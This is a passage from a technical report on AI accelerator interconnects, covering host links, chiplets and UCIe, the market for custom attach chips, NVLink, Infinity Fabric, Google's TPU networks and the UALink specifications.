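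The adapter can buffer only a little data, so it has to read from memory as fast as it sends. An 800 Gb/s port therefore needs a host link that carries 100 GB/s each way. Sixteen lanes of PCIe 5.0 carry 63 GB/s, which would limit the port to about 500 Gb/s. Sixteen lanes of PCIe 6.0 carry 118 GB/s, or about 111 GB/s after a 16-byte header on every 256 bytes of data. That lets the port run at full speed with about a tenth of the link to spare. A 1.6 Tb/s port would need 200 GB/s, which requires PCIe 7.0 or twice as many lanes.

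If the network adapter connects to the processor, network traffic competes with other traffic on the accelerator's link to that processor. A PCIe switch that joins the adapter directly to the accelerator avoids this, and NVIDIA builds such a switch into its ConnectX-8 adapter.

### Security and management co-processors

A security co-processor controls which firmware the accelerator may run. When the power comes on, it checks the firmware's digital signature against a key fixed in the hardware and starts the accelerator only if the signature is valid. It also computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. In a step called attestation, customers can check this signed fingerprint before they send confidential model weights to the machine.

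The same co-processor can supply keys for encrypting traffic, but it is usually far too slow to encrypt 100 GB/s itself, so the link's own circuits have to do it. PCIe, for example, has an optional encryption feature that both ends of a link must support.

Management controllers collect temperatures, voltages and error counts from the whole tray and report them over a separate, slow network. Operators can use the same network to update firmware or restart a part, even when the main processor has crashed. A rising error count on one lane can reveal a failing cable before it stops a job.

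Some companies combine several of these functions. Data processing units (DPUs) are network adapters with their own processor cores. AWS's similar Nitro cards run networking, storage and security outside the server's main processor. Designs differ between cloud companies, which makes equipment harder to share. In October 2026, Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle set up a working group at the Open Compute Project to standardise data-centre hardware security, according to Marvell's *Press Releases*.

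### Input/output chiplets and UCIe

The circuits for an external link can also sit on a chiplet, a small die in the same package as the accelerator's compute die. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for connecting the two dies. A consortium whose founders include Intel, AMD, Arm, TSMC and Samsung published the first version in 2022.

When the compute die writes to another accelerator's memory, the request crosses to the input/output chiplet over many short parallel wires. The chiplet converts the request to the external protocol, such as PCIe or UALink, and sends it out over fewer, faster lanes. Replies and incoming requests take the reverse path.

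In UCIe's version for dense packaging, one module has 64 lanes in each direction and spans at most about 2 millimetres. At 32 GT/s, it carries 256 GB/s each way, the same as sixteen lanes of PCIe 7.0. UCIe 3.0, from 2025, doubles the maximum rate to 64 GT/s. The short distance keeps the signal strong, so the circuits can be small and data crosses in a few nanoseconds.

Marvell says its die-to-die link carries 10 to 20 terabits per second per millimetre of chip edge and uses about 0.3 picojoules per bit. Blackwell's NVLink carries 14.4 terabits per second, counting both directions. A die-to-die link that fast would use about 4 watts. At 10 terabits per second per millimetre, it would need less than 1.5 millimetres of edge if Marvell's figure also counts both directions. The package would still need circuits for the external link, which would use additional power.

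Moving these circuits off the compute die leaves more room for arithmetic. Link circuits contain a lot of analogue electronics, which shrinks much less than digital logic with each new manufacturing process, so it can make sense to produce them separately in an older, cheaper process. Marvell advertises 1.7 times as much useful compute area for a design with input/output chiplets, but that design also replaces the standard HBM interface with a custom one, so the gain from the chiplets alone is unclear.

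To work together, chiplets that use UCIe must also match in packaging method, wire layout and the protocol they carry over the short link. AMD has put input/output circuits on a separate die in its server processors since 2019, using its own connection between the dies.

### Building, licensing or adding a chiplet

These circuits determine which standards an accelerator can use. The external lanes set the possible speeds and signal types, and the controller behind them produces the packets or flits that the protocol requires. A retimer or switch can extend a PCIe link but cannot convert it to NVLink. A bridge chip could translate between two protocols, but it would add delay and lose any function that only one of them supports.

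A designer can provide the circuits in three main ways. Companies rarely build the same accelerator in all three, so the comparison below is based on how each method works.

| Method | Time | Silicon area | Dependence on a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the link in-house | Longest, with test chips for each new manufacturing process | All of the link is on the compute die, but the designer can leave out unneeded functions | Lowest, apart from the chip manufacturer |
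| License design blocks | Shorter if the seller has already tested them in the chosen process | All of the link is on the compute die, sometimes with functions the buyer does not need | On the seller for fixes and versions for new processes |
| Add a chiplet | Shortest if a suitable chiplet exists, but the combined package needs its own testing | Least on the compute die, more in the package as a whole | Highest, since every accelerator needs a physical part from the supplier |

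The main reason to license link circuits is to save time. Marvell estimates that it takes three to four years to get from a new manufacturing process to a shipped product, and it tests its link circuits before product development starts. Sellers also work ahead of the standards. In March 2026, Marvell planned to demonstrate circuits running at PCIe 8.0's 256 GT/s, according to Electronics Media's *Marvell to Showcase Industry-leading, End-to-End Connectivity Solutions for AI Data Center Infrastructure*, although PCI-SIG does not plan to finish that specification until 2028. A young accelerator company could hardly do this work alone, but it can license the circuits, as Positron AI did with Cadence's for PCIe 6.0.

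Chiplets are most attractive to a designer who is unsure which standard will win. The same compute die could go into one package with a UALink chiplet and another with an NVLink chiplet. NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme and the UALink chiplet specification make this possible. However, a chiplet can supply only the lower layers of the protocol, so it cannot give a compute die the ability to issue loads and stores to remote memory if the die lacks it.

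### Why cloud companies order custom versions

A standard adapter or security chip serves many buyers, so it includes functions that a particular cloud company does not use and may lack ones it needs. Large operators often have their own network protocols, security rules and management software. A custom chip lets them build these in and leave out functions they don't need. Marvell's *The Next Big Custom Market* says that cloud companies have seen the results of customising their processors and now want custom adapters, CXL controllers and security chips too. ABI Research's *Marvell's Custom AI Strategy Is Starting to Pay Off* reports that Meta, for example, worked with Marvell on a custom network adapter.

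Futurum's *Marvell Q1 FY 2027 Raises Full-Year Outlook on AI Data Center Demand* reports that Marvell also links growth in XPU attach to inference needs such as storing the KV cache.

Custom chips pay off only in large numbers, because the buyer has to cover the design cost. They can also tie the buyer to one supplier. According to Converge Digest, Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, told investors that "once you're in, you're in pole position for the next design". That advantage for Marvell is a reason for its customers to keep a second supplier.

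### The size of the market

In June 2025, Marvell forecast that the market for custom XPU attach would grow from $0.6 billion in 2023 to $14.6 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure is part of a $94 billion market for data-centre chips that Marvell could supply. The company based the forecast on its own estimates and those of research firms, and it has an interest in a high number.

The $14.6 billion covers only custom chips. Marvell estimates that spending on all XPU attach, including standard products, will be $58 billion in 2028, so it expects about a quarter of the spending to go to custom chips.

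Marvell has since raised its overall forecast. In October 2026, it put its total market at about $400 billion by 2030, according to 杨's *Marvell大涨！上调2028年营收预期至200亿美元，数据中心需求强劲*. The article gives no separate figure for XPU attach. The older share is not a reliable way to estimate one, because the two forecasts are for different years and may cover different products.

Marvell's own sales are still much smaller. Its whole custom business brought in about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped*. Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) 2026 Evercore Global TMT Conference summary* (2026) reports a projection of $3 billion from XPU attach alone by 2028, mainly from CXL and custom network adapters. That is almost exactly Marvell's 20% target share of the forecast $14.6 billion market, so the projection does little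 to confirm the market forecast independently.

Orders offer some evidence of growth. In June 2025, 13 of Marvell's 18 custom projects were for XPU attach, and Futurum reports that the company expects more than ten such projects to reach higher volumes in fiscal 2028. Marvell also described more than 50 further opportunities, about two-thirds of them for XPU attach, with lifetime revenue of $75 billion. These are less certain, and *Marvell custom AI event* quotes Barclays analysts who warned that they would bring in no revenue before 2028.

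### Rival suppliers

Marvell popularized the term "XPU attach", but it has strong competitors for every part. Converge Digest names Broadcom, Astera Labs and Credo as its rivals in retimer-based products. The table lists the main suppliers of the other parts.

| Part | Suppliers other than Marvell |
|---|---|
| Retimers and active cables | Astera Labs, Broadcom, Credo |
| Network adapters and DPUs | NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD, Intel |
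| Management controllers | ASPEED, Nuvoton |
| Licensed link and UCIe circuits | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave |
| Custom chip design | Broadcom, MediaTek, Alchip, GUC |

Some of the largest potential customers are also competitors. AWS designs its own Nitro chips, and Google and Microsoft have developed their own security chips. NVIDIA supplies the processor, network adapters and DPUs for its own racks, so outside suppliers of these parts must sell mainly to companies that build their own accelerators.

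## NVLink, Infinity Fabric and ICI: single-vendor scale-up networks

NVIDIA's NVLink, AMD's Infinity Fabric and Google's ICI are the scale-up networks that have been in use the longest. Each company designs its accelerators and links together and controls the protocol. NVIDIA puts switches between its GPUs, AMD has wired groups of eight GPUs directly to one another, and Google connects each TPU to its neighbours in a grid.

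### The parts of NVLink

NVLink consists of link circuits on each GPU, switch chips called NVSwitches, management software and programming libraries. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has nine trays of four switch chips, and about 5,000 copper cables connect them to the GPUs. By NVIDIA's figures, each tray carries 28.8 TB/s, counting both directions. That is 3.6 TB/s per chip in each direction, the same as a Blackwell switch chip, so NVIDIA doubled the rack's switching capacity by using 36 chips instead of 18.

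When the rack starts, central software, including a program called the fabric manager, finds the GPUs, switches and working links. It gives each GPU a short local identifier and writes a forwarding table into every switch, so the switches do not have to compute routes. Xu and colleagues found such central managers in most of the scale-up networks whose routing is public. The same software monitors the links and handles failures. NVIDIA says operators can replace a switch tray in the Vera Rubin rack while the rest of the rack keeps running. If traffic spreads evenly over the switches, removing one of the nine trays reduces each GPU's bandwidth by a ninth.

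Programs can use NVLink through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which lets code on one GPU load from and store to another GPU's memory. The NVSHMEM library offers "put" and "get" operations for copying blocks, and atomic updates. Most AI software instead calls NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collectives, which detects how the GPUs are connected and chooses an algorithm.

### A remote read

Suppose a program on GPU A needs a value from GPU B's memory, and the software has already mapped that part of B's memory into A's address space.

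1. A thread on GPU A executes an ordinary load instruction. The GPU's address-translation hardware recognises that the address belongs to GPU B.
2. GPU A puts the request in a packet with B's identifier and sends it over one of its links, provided that it has credits from the switch.
3. The switch looks up the identifier in its forwarding table and sends the packet out through the port that leads to B. If noise damages the packet on either cable, link-level retry replaces it.
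4. GPU B's hardware reads the value and returns it. No program on B takes part.
5. The reply passes through a switch, and the waiting thread on A continues.

A GPU keeps thousands of threads in progress and can run others while one waits for data. It can therefore use loads to fetch much more data than a processor core could over PCIe, although its DMA engines can also handle bulk copies.

### AllReduce with the switch doing the adding

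An ordinary switch only forwards data, so the GPUs must do all the additions in an AllReduce. NVIDIA's switches have been able to do the additions since their third generation, which arrived with the H100. The technique, which NVIDIA calls SHARP, relies on two operations: the switch can read the same location on every GPU and return the sum, and it can copy one write to every GPU.

With eight GPUs, the AllReduce works as follows:

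1. Each GPU takes responsibility for one eighth of the block. The GPUs first confirm to one another that their data is ready.
2. Each GPU asks the switches for the sum of its slice. The switches fetch that slice from all eight GPUs, add the eight versions and return one result.
3. Each GPU writes its finished slice once, and the switches deliver a copy to every GPU.

In step 2, each GPU sends out all eight of its slices, one for each sum. In step 3, it sends one more. For n GPUs, the total is (n + 1)/n times the size of the block, compared with 2(n − 1)/n for a ring. Applied to the 268.4 MB block from Llama 3.1 405B, the formulas give these totals:

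| GPUs | Sent by each GPU in a ring | Sent by each GPU with in-network reduction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 470 MB | 302 MB | 36% |
| 72 | 529 MB | 272 MB | 49% |

The eight-GPU AllReduce now needs 151 to 302 GB/s, down from 235 to 470 GB/s, to finish in 1 to 2 milliseconds. Small transfers are also faster, because two exchanges and a readiness check replace the ring's fourteen rounds.

A presentation by NVIDIA (2025) lists a Blackwell rack's bandwidth as 130 TB/s for All-to-All and 260 TB/s for AllReduce, although the links are equally fast in both cases. The higher number evidently includes the traffic that the switches save, which approaches half in a large group. All-to-All has no such saving, because every GPU needs different data and there is nothing to add up.

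NVIDIA says the switches in the Vera Rubin rack can perform 130 trillion additions or similar operations per second on one-byte numbers. At the 1.8 TB/s per GPU that NVIDIA originally announced, 72 GPUs send 130 trillion such numbers per second, so the switches can process them as fast as they arrive. The switches still have to wait for the last GPU to produce its data, so in-network reduction does not reduce the delay that Devraj and colleagues measured.

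### From eight GPUs to 576

NVIDIA introduced NVLink in 2016. The first DGX-1 server had eight GPUs with four links each, too few to connect every pair, so GPUs without a direct link communicated over PCIe. In 2018, switches allowed every pair to communicate over NVLink.

| Year | System | GPUs in the domain | One-way bandwidth per GPU | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | DGX-1 (P100) | 8 | 80 GB/s | Direct links between some pairs |
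| 2018 | DGX-2 (V100) | 16 | 150 GB/s | Switches |
| 2020 | DGX A100 | 8 | 300 GB/s | Switches |
| 2022 | DGX H100 | 8 | 450 GB/s | Switches that can add |
| 2024 | GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 900 GB/s | One layer of switches across a rack |
| 2026 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,500 GB/s | One layer of switches across a rack |
| Announced | Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 | – | One larger rack, called Kyber |
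| Announced | Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | – | Two layers of switches across eight racks |

A dash marks a planned system whose bandwidth could still change.

Bandwidth per GPU grew about elevenfold from the first generation of NVLink to Blackwell. NVIDIA describes the Blackwell rack's 130 TB/s as 800 times the bandwidth of the first generation, which is correct only if a rack of 72 GPUs is compared with a single P100.

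The product names are also misleading, because NVIDIA changed how it counts GPUs twice. A Rubin GPU has two large silicon dies in one package. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*, NVIDIA announced in March 2025 that it would count dies instead of packages. A rack of 72 packages therefore became "NVL144". NVIDIA later went back to counting packages, and an editor's note on an NVIDIA blog post records the change from Vera Rubin NVL144 to Vera Rubin NVL72.

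The "NVL144" in older material is therefore now called NVL72, while the current NVL144 is the Kyber rack with 144 packages. "NVL576" used to mean a single Kyber rack with 144 packages of four dies each. It now means eight racks with 72 packages each, which is four times as many packages.

Only the NVL72 version of Vera Rubin is in volume production. NVIDIA lists racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. On 1 December 2026, the company said it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). That is at least 72,000 GPUs a month.

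The timing of the larger systems is less certain. Shilov (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that NVIDIA insisted its roadmap was intact but did not address a rumour that the Kyber NVL144 racks had slipped from 2027 to 2028.

In the NVL576 design, copper still connects the GPUs to switches in their own rack, and optical links connect those switches to a second layer. Data sent to another rack crosses three switches instead of one. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA has a working prototype, Polyphe, built from older GB200 hardware. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect the NVL576 to sell in low volumes for testing. They see this system as a step towards the NVL1152, which would join eight Kyber racks in Feynman, the generation after Rubin. They warn that these plans are likely to change.

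### What NVLink Fusion offers

Until 2025, using NVLink generally meant buying NVIDIA's GPUs. NVLink Fusion lets other companies connect their own accelerators or processors over NVLink. NVIDIA says the offer includes the link circuits, a chiplet, the switches and the rack, with its cables, power supply and liquid cooling.

A company with its own accelerator can connect it to NVIDIA's switches by giving the compute die a UCIe port. NVIDIA supplies a chiplet for the package that converts between UCIe and NVLink. A company with its own processor can license the NVLink-C2C circuits and attach NVIDIA's GPUs to that processor. Customers can also combine their own accelerator and processor, and choose their network adapters and scale-out switches.

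NVIDIA keeps the protocol specification and the switch design to itself, so a Fusion customer cannot build an NVLink switch or buy one from another company, and depends on NVIDIA's schedule for faster versions. NVIDIA has since extended Fusion beyond networking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reports that Fusion partners will have access to a custom HBM base die, the layer at the bottom of each memory stack.

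Several companies have announced plans:

- **AWS** intends to use Fusion for Trainium4, in NVIDIA's rack design but with AWS's own Graviton processors, network adapters and Nitro cards.
- **Fujitsu** is developing a processor, MONAKA-X, that can connect to NVIDIA GPUs in FugakuNEXT, a supercomputer planned by the Japanese research institute RIKEN.
- **MediaTek**, a Taiwanese chip designer, will adopt Fusion to serve cloud companies and developers of frontier models, according to Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia and MediaTek build AI edge-to-cloud platforms*.
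- **d-Matrix** will use it to link its Raptor AI chips, Holloway (2026), in *d-Matrix to use Nvidia NVLink Fusion tech in AI servers*, reports.
- **Rebellions**, a Korean company, plans to connect its R200 inference chips, and SK Telecom plans to deploy the resulting racks, as NVIDIA announced in November 2026.

These are commitments to build products, so they show demand for the technology but don't yet show how well it works with other firms' chips. Evertiq's *Nvidia and MediaTek deepen partnership across AI infrastructure, PCs and automotive* (2026) reports that NVIDIA bought $3.5 billion of MediaTek's convertible bonds as part of one of these deals. MediaTek also helps Google design TPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's GPUs and use a different network.

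### Infinity Fabric: eight GPUs with direct links

AMD uses the name Infinity Fabric for connections at several scales, from links between dies inside a package to links between processors and GPUs. In AMD's MI300X and MI325X servers, Infinity Fabric connects eight GPUs in a full mesh, with a link between every pair. Each GPU has seven links, and the server has 28 in total. The mesh needs no switch, which avoids the cost, power use and delay a switch would add.

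An MI300X link carries 64 GB/s each way, so the seven links together carry 448 GB/s, almost the same as an H100's NVLink. How much of that a program can use depends on which GPUs are communicating. In an eight-way AllReduce, each GPU can send slices to all seven others at once. The Llama block then takes about 1.05 milliseconds at full link speed, compared with 1.04 on an H100 server without in-network reduction.

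If only two GPUs share the work, however, each sends the other 268.4 MB. Only one of a GPU's seven links connects to the other, so the transfer takes 4.2 milliseconds unless software relays some of the data through other GPUs. Between two H100s, a switch can provide the full 450 GB/s, and the transfer takes 0.6 milliseconds.

A full mesh also scales poorly: connecting 72 GPUs would take 71 links on each GPU and 2,556 in total. AMD therefore uses switches in its Helios rack, with the UALink protocol running over Ethernet.

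AMD documents its products and programming tools but keeps much of the Infinity Fabric protocol private. Xu and colleagues had to leave its routing, transport and load balancing blank in their comparison of eleven scale-up networks for lack of public information.

### ICI: a grid of TPUs

Google's Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI) also uses direct links, but connects each chip to only a few others. In an Ironwood system, the chips form a three-dimensional torus, so each has six neighbours. Every TPU contains a small router that forwards data to chips further away, so the network needs no separate packet switches.

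The basic unit is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, which fills one rack. Wccftech describes the rack as 16 boards with four chips each. A full system of 9,216 chips has 144 cubes. Each of a cube's six faces has 16 chips, so 96 links run from the cube over optical fibre to optical circuit switches.

An optical circuit switch uses tiny movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre into another. Its delay and power use are very low because it does not read or route individual packets, or convert the light into an electrical signal. Changing a connection takes milliseconds, far too long to respond to individual transfers, so Google sets the mirrors before a job starts.

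The switches let Google choose which cubes are neighbours. To build a torus of 8 × 4 × 4 chips, they connect one cube's right face to a second cube's left face, and the second cube's right face to the first cube's left face. The two cubes can be anywhere in the system. If a chip fails, Google can use the same switches to replace it with a spare, then restart the job from its last saved state, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). An NVLink domain has no comparable way to bring in a GPU from a distant rack.

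Routing is fixed in advance too. A Google library called libtpunet gives every pair of chips in a job exactly one path, choosing the paths together so that they do not overload the same links. According to Xu and colleagues, a packet may take one detour in each dimension to get round a broken link, after which it follows the shortest path.

A torus suits collectives in which chips exchange data only with their neighbours. AllReduce, for example, can run as rings along each dimension, so every transfer crosses a single link. All-to-All is harder because data must also reach distant chips. If the 9,216 chips form a torus of 16 × 24 × 24, data for the most distant chip takes 8 + 12 + 12 = 32 hops and uses capacity on every link along the way. AWS abandoned the torus in Trainium3 because of this same weakness.

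### Google's 2026 TPUs

Google responded by splitting its eighth-generation TPU into two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware reported the launch in April 2026 (*Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*) and expected both chips to reach cloud customers later that year.

The 8t keeps the three-dimensional torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the 8t's ICI bandwidth as twice that of the previous generation. Larger jobs also use Virgo, a separate packet-switched network that can connect more than 134,000 chips.

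For the 8i, Google replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly. It has three levels:

1. Each board has four chips and 16 links leading off the board.
2. Eight boards form a group. Each board uses 11 of its 16 links to connect to the other seven over copper.
3. Up to 36 groups form a pod, connected through optical circuit switches. The five remaining links on each board give a group 40 in total, enough for one to each of the other 35 groups.

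The pod has 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at once. The longest path takes seven hops, compared with 16 in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus of the same size. Seven hops is consistent with a route that has one hop inside each of four boards, two copper hops between boards and one optical hop between groups. Gupta and Mugazambi say this improves latency by up to 50% for jobs that communicate heavily, but they do not break the figure down by model.

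According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, the 8i also has 19.2 Tb/s of ICI bandwidth per chip, double the previous generation. Google normally counts both directions for ICI, so this would be 1.2 TB/s one way, somewhat less than the 1.5 TB/s of a Rubin GPU.

Without packet switches, Google cannot do additions in the network the way NVIDIA does. The 8i instead has a collectives engine on the same die as its network links. Data arriving from another chip can go through the engine without first travelling to the compute dies or HBM. Google says this cuts the on-chip delay of a collective by a factor of five. The chips still have to send one another the partial sums, so the engine does not reduce traffic the way a switch that does the additions can.

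### The case for one vendor, and against it

The main argument for single-vendor design is that one company can develop the hardware and software for a feature together, whereas a consortium has to agree on the feature before its members can start building it. In-network reduction, for example, needs an instruction on the GPU, adders in the switch and a library that uses them when appropriate, and NVIDIA could introduce all three together. Google could likewise build a network with no general interface for remote memory because it also writes the compiler that plans the transfers.

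NVIDIA adds that NVLink has been in production for nearly a decade, so customers take less risk with it than with a new standard. AWS's plan to move from its own PCIe-based network to NVLink for Trainium4 supports this.

The performance claims are harder to assess. NVIDIA's own figures for NVLink are a third of the latency and ten times the packet rate of off-the-shelf Ethernet, which is a weaker baseline than switches designed for scale-up networks. NVIDIA also cites a 50-fold gain in inference performance per watt from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell. That gain includes the effects of a new GPU and new software as well as a larger domain, so it does not isolate the network's contribution.

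The main argument against single-vendor networks is dependence on one supplier. When NVIDIA lowered Vera Rubin's listed NVLink bandwidth by a sixth in autumn 2026, customers could not turn to another maker of NVLink switches. A delay to Kyber would also hold back anyone who had planned around a 144-GPU domain. Fusion gives companies a choice of accelerator, but they still depend on NVIDIA. A company could partly reduce this dependence by switching to another supplier's chiplet, but it would also have to replace its switches and adapt its software.

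Secrecy causes a separate problem. Xu and colleagues calculated or bounded the share of each packet that carries useful data for several open designs, but they could not do so for current versions of NVLink because NVIDIA has not published enough of the packet format. Outside engineers can measure NVLink's performance, but they often cannot tell whether a delay comes from the protocol, the switch or the software. They also cannot build a compatible part without NVIDIA's permission.

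A single vendor may also use more than one network. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology for $20 billion, and its racks of Groq inference chips use Groq's own direct links. Traffic between those chips and the GPUs crosses Ethernet. Patel and colleagues expect the chips to support NVLink only in a later generation.

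## UALink: an open standard for accelerator memory access

UALink, short for Ultra Accelerator Link, lets accelerators read, write and atomically update one another's memory through switches that more than one company can supply. A group of chipmakers and cloud companies announced it in May 2024, formed a consortium that October and published the first specification, UALink 200G 1.0, in April 2025. The group based it on AMD's Infinity Fabric protocol, according to Onufryk, Kalyanasundharam and Petersen's *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview* (2025). Anyone who accepts an evaluation agreement can download the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025), which contains the kind of detail that NVIDIA keeps private for NVLink.

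### A remote write

When accelerator A writes to accelerator B's memory, one request can carry at most 256 bytes. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam) describes the layers the write passes through, and *Breaking Down UPLI* (Jamdagni, 2026) adds detail on the request and the reply.

1. A's hardware recognises that the address belongs to B. It creates a write request with the address, the identifiers of both accelerators and a tag that will match the reply to the request.
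2. The transaction layer packs requests, replies and data into 64-byte flits. The 256 bytes of data fill four of them. The request takes another 16 bytes, or 8 if the hardware can compress the address, and shares a flit with other requests and replies.
3. The link layer packs these small flits into a 640-byte flit. Headers take up 8 bytes and an error-detecting code takes 4, which leaves 628 for the transaction layer.
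4. The physical layer adds error correction, which lengthens the flit to 680 bytes, and sends it over one, two or four lanes. Each lane signals at 212.5 Gb/s to deliver 200 Gb/s (212.5 × 640 ÷ 680). Four lanes carry 100 GB/s, so the flit takes 6.4 nanoseconds to send.
5. The switch corrects small errors and uses link-level retry for larger ones. It then unpacks the flit, which may also hold requests for other accelerators. It looks up B's identifier and packs the write into a new flit for the port that leads to B, provided that it has credits.
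6. B translates the address into a location in its own memory, writes the data and creates a reply of 4 or 8 bytes with a status code.
7. The reply returns through a switch, and A uses the tag to mark the write as complete.

The electrical part of UALink's physical layer is ordinary Ethernet, but UALink changes the error correction. Ethernet normally spreads neighbouring data over several error-correction blocks, so a burst of noise damages each block a little instead of ruining one, but the receiver has to wait for all of them. UALink can spread data over only one or two blocks, which shortens the wait but makes long bursts harder to repair. It also fits each flit exactly into one block, so the receiver loses only one flit when it cannot repair a block.

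The consortium aims for a round trip of less than a microsecond over cables shorter than 4 metres. APNIC Blog's *Scale up fabrics* (2025) estimates 471 nanoseconds for a request through one switch. A reply that takes as long would bring the total to 942, leaving less than 58 nanoseconds for B to access its own memory. The target also assumes an uncongested switch. If many accelerators write to B at once, they have to wait for credits. APNIC Blog suggests that pairs of accelerators could also exchange credits end to end, so that senders hold back before the switch fills up.

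### Full and nearly empty flits

A link flit is always 640 bytes long, even when it carries less data. If A's 256 bytes travel alone, Xu and colleagues calculate that only 40% of the flit is useful data. UALink's developers advertise up to 93% of peak bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects*, but that figure describes different traffic.

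An example by Kalyanasundharam accounts for the higher one. Accelerators write steadily in both directions, so each direction carries new writes together with replies to the writes coming the other way. Five 256-byte writes fill 20 transaction flits with data. Five compressed requests take 40 bytes, five replies take 20 and a message returning credits takes 4, which adds up to exactly one more 64-byte flit. Data therefore fills 20 of 21 transaction flits. Including the overhead of the link flit, the useful share is:

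20/21 × 628/640 = 93.5%

Reaching this figure requires full-size writes, addresses that compress well, and enough queued traffic to fill every flit. A large AllReduce or All-to-All can meet these conditions. The same method gives rough upper limits for other traffic. In every row except the last, traffic flows steadily in both directions.

| Traffic | Useful share of link bandwidth |
|---|---|
| 256-byte writes, compressed requests | 93.5% |
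| 256-byte writes, uncompressed requests | 90.6% |
| 64-byte writes, compressed requests | 83% |
| 8-byte atomic additions, compressed requests | 18% |
| One 256-byte write alone in a flit | 40% |

The 40% figure applies to a nearly idle link. A program might send one 256-byte write, wait a microsecond for the reply and then send the next. Each flit would be 40% useful data, but the link would move only 0.26 GB/s of a possible 100 GB/s. Shorter flits would hardly help, because the program would still spend nearly all its time waiting. On a busy link, other requests fill the empty space in each flit, even if they are for different accelerators.

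Small transfers waste more bandwidth on a busy link. An atomic addition may use only 8 bytes of data, but data travels in units of at least 32 bytes, and the operation also needs a request and a reply. For comparison, Xu and colleagues put the share of useful bytes in a 256-byte RDMA write over ordinary Ethernet at 76.6%. UALink therefore has an advantage for steady streams of such writes, but the comparison is of little use for a single write, where delay matters more than the share of useful bytes.

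### Identifiers and the single switch level

UALink's 10-bit identifiers allow up to 1,024 accelerators in a pod, but in practice the number of ports on each switch limits pods to a smaller size. UALink does not allow links between switches, so every switch needs a port for every accelerator in the pod.

A designer can enlarge the pod by giving each accelerator fewer lanes to each switch. Suppose every accelerator has 64 lanes and every switch has 256. Sixteen switches can connect 64 accelerators, with four lanes from each accelerator to each switch. Connecting 256 accelerators at the same bandwidth takes 64 switches, with one lane from each accelerator to each switch. The number of switches per accelerator stays the same, but a flit takes 25.6 nanoseconds to send over one lane, compared with 6.4 over four.

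A pod of 1,024 accelerators would need switches with at least 1,024 lanes, or 25.6 TB/s in each direction. That is about seven times the capacity of a Blackwell NVLink switch chip. Onufryk and colleagues recommend UALink for one or two racks, either UALink or Ethernet for three or four, and Ethernet for anything larger.

### Coherence in software

UALink leaves cache coherence to software. If accelerator C has cached a value from B's memory and A changes it, software has to make C discard its copy before C starts a step that depends on A's results.

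This is a reasonable burden for AI programs, which already divide their work into steps with known data exchanges between them. It also saves hardware, because no device needs a directory like the one in shared CXL 3.0 memory. Onufryk and colleagues put the area of UALink's transaction layer at about 0.3 square millimetres in a 3-nanometre process.

### Dividing a pod among tenants

A cloud company can split a pod into virtual pods and give each to a different customer, or tenant. Software called the pod controller assigns accelerators to each virtual pod, and the switches' routing tables let an accelerator communicate only with others in the same virtual pod. Xu and colleagues note that an accelerator can belong to only one virtual pod at a time, and that tenants cannot share fractions of an accelerator.

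A failed link or accelerator should affect only one virtual pod, because the switch can reset the ports involved without disturbing the rest. But Onufryk and colleagues say an error inside the switch chip may affect the whole pod and require applications to restart.

Tenants have less protection from one another's traffic. Each switch port serves a single accelerator, so tenants do not compete for links, but they may compete for buffers and paths inside the switch. UALink's virtual channels separate classes of traffic but do not guarantee any tenant a minimum bandwidth or a maximum delay.

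An optional feature called UALinkSec protects data from someone who taps a cable, which routing tables cannot do. It encrypts requests, replies and data from one accelerator to the other, so the switch can forward the traffic without being able to read the data. It can also detect traffic that an attacker has altered or replayed. On machines with confidential computing, which shields a customer's software from the cloud company, that software controls the encryption.

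### The April 2026 specifications

The consortium published a second set of specifications in April 2026. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 adds in-network compute, chiplet support and 200G performance* and the UALink Consortium's *Specifications* describe four documents.

| Document | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Common Specification 2.0 | Adds collectives that switches carry out |
| 200G Data Link and Physical Layers 2.0 | Moves the lower layers into a separate document |
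| Manageability | Defines central management through existing standards such as Redfish and gNMI |
| Chiplet | Defines how to add UALink through a chiplet that complies with UCIe 3.0 |

Because the lower layers have their own document, the consortium can adopt a faster lane without revising the rest of the standard. Its chair said in Converge Digest's *Kurtis Bowman, Chairman, UALink Consortium* that the lanes could later move from 200 to 400 and 800 Gb/s.

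Common 2.0 defines two levels of collectives, both optional. At the simpler level, a switch can copy one write to several accelerators, or read from several accelerators and return the combined result. These operations resemble those that NVIDIA's switches use for AllReduce. The accelerators still issue a request for each piece of data.

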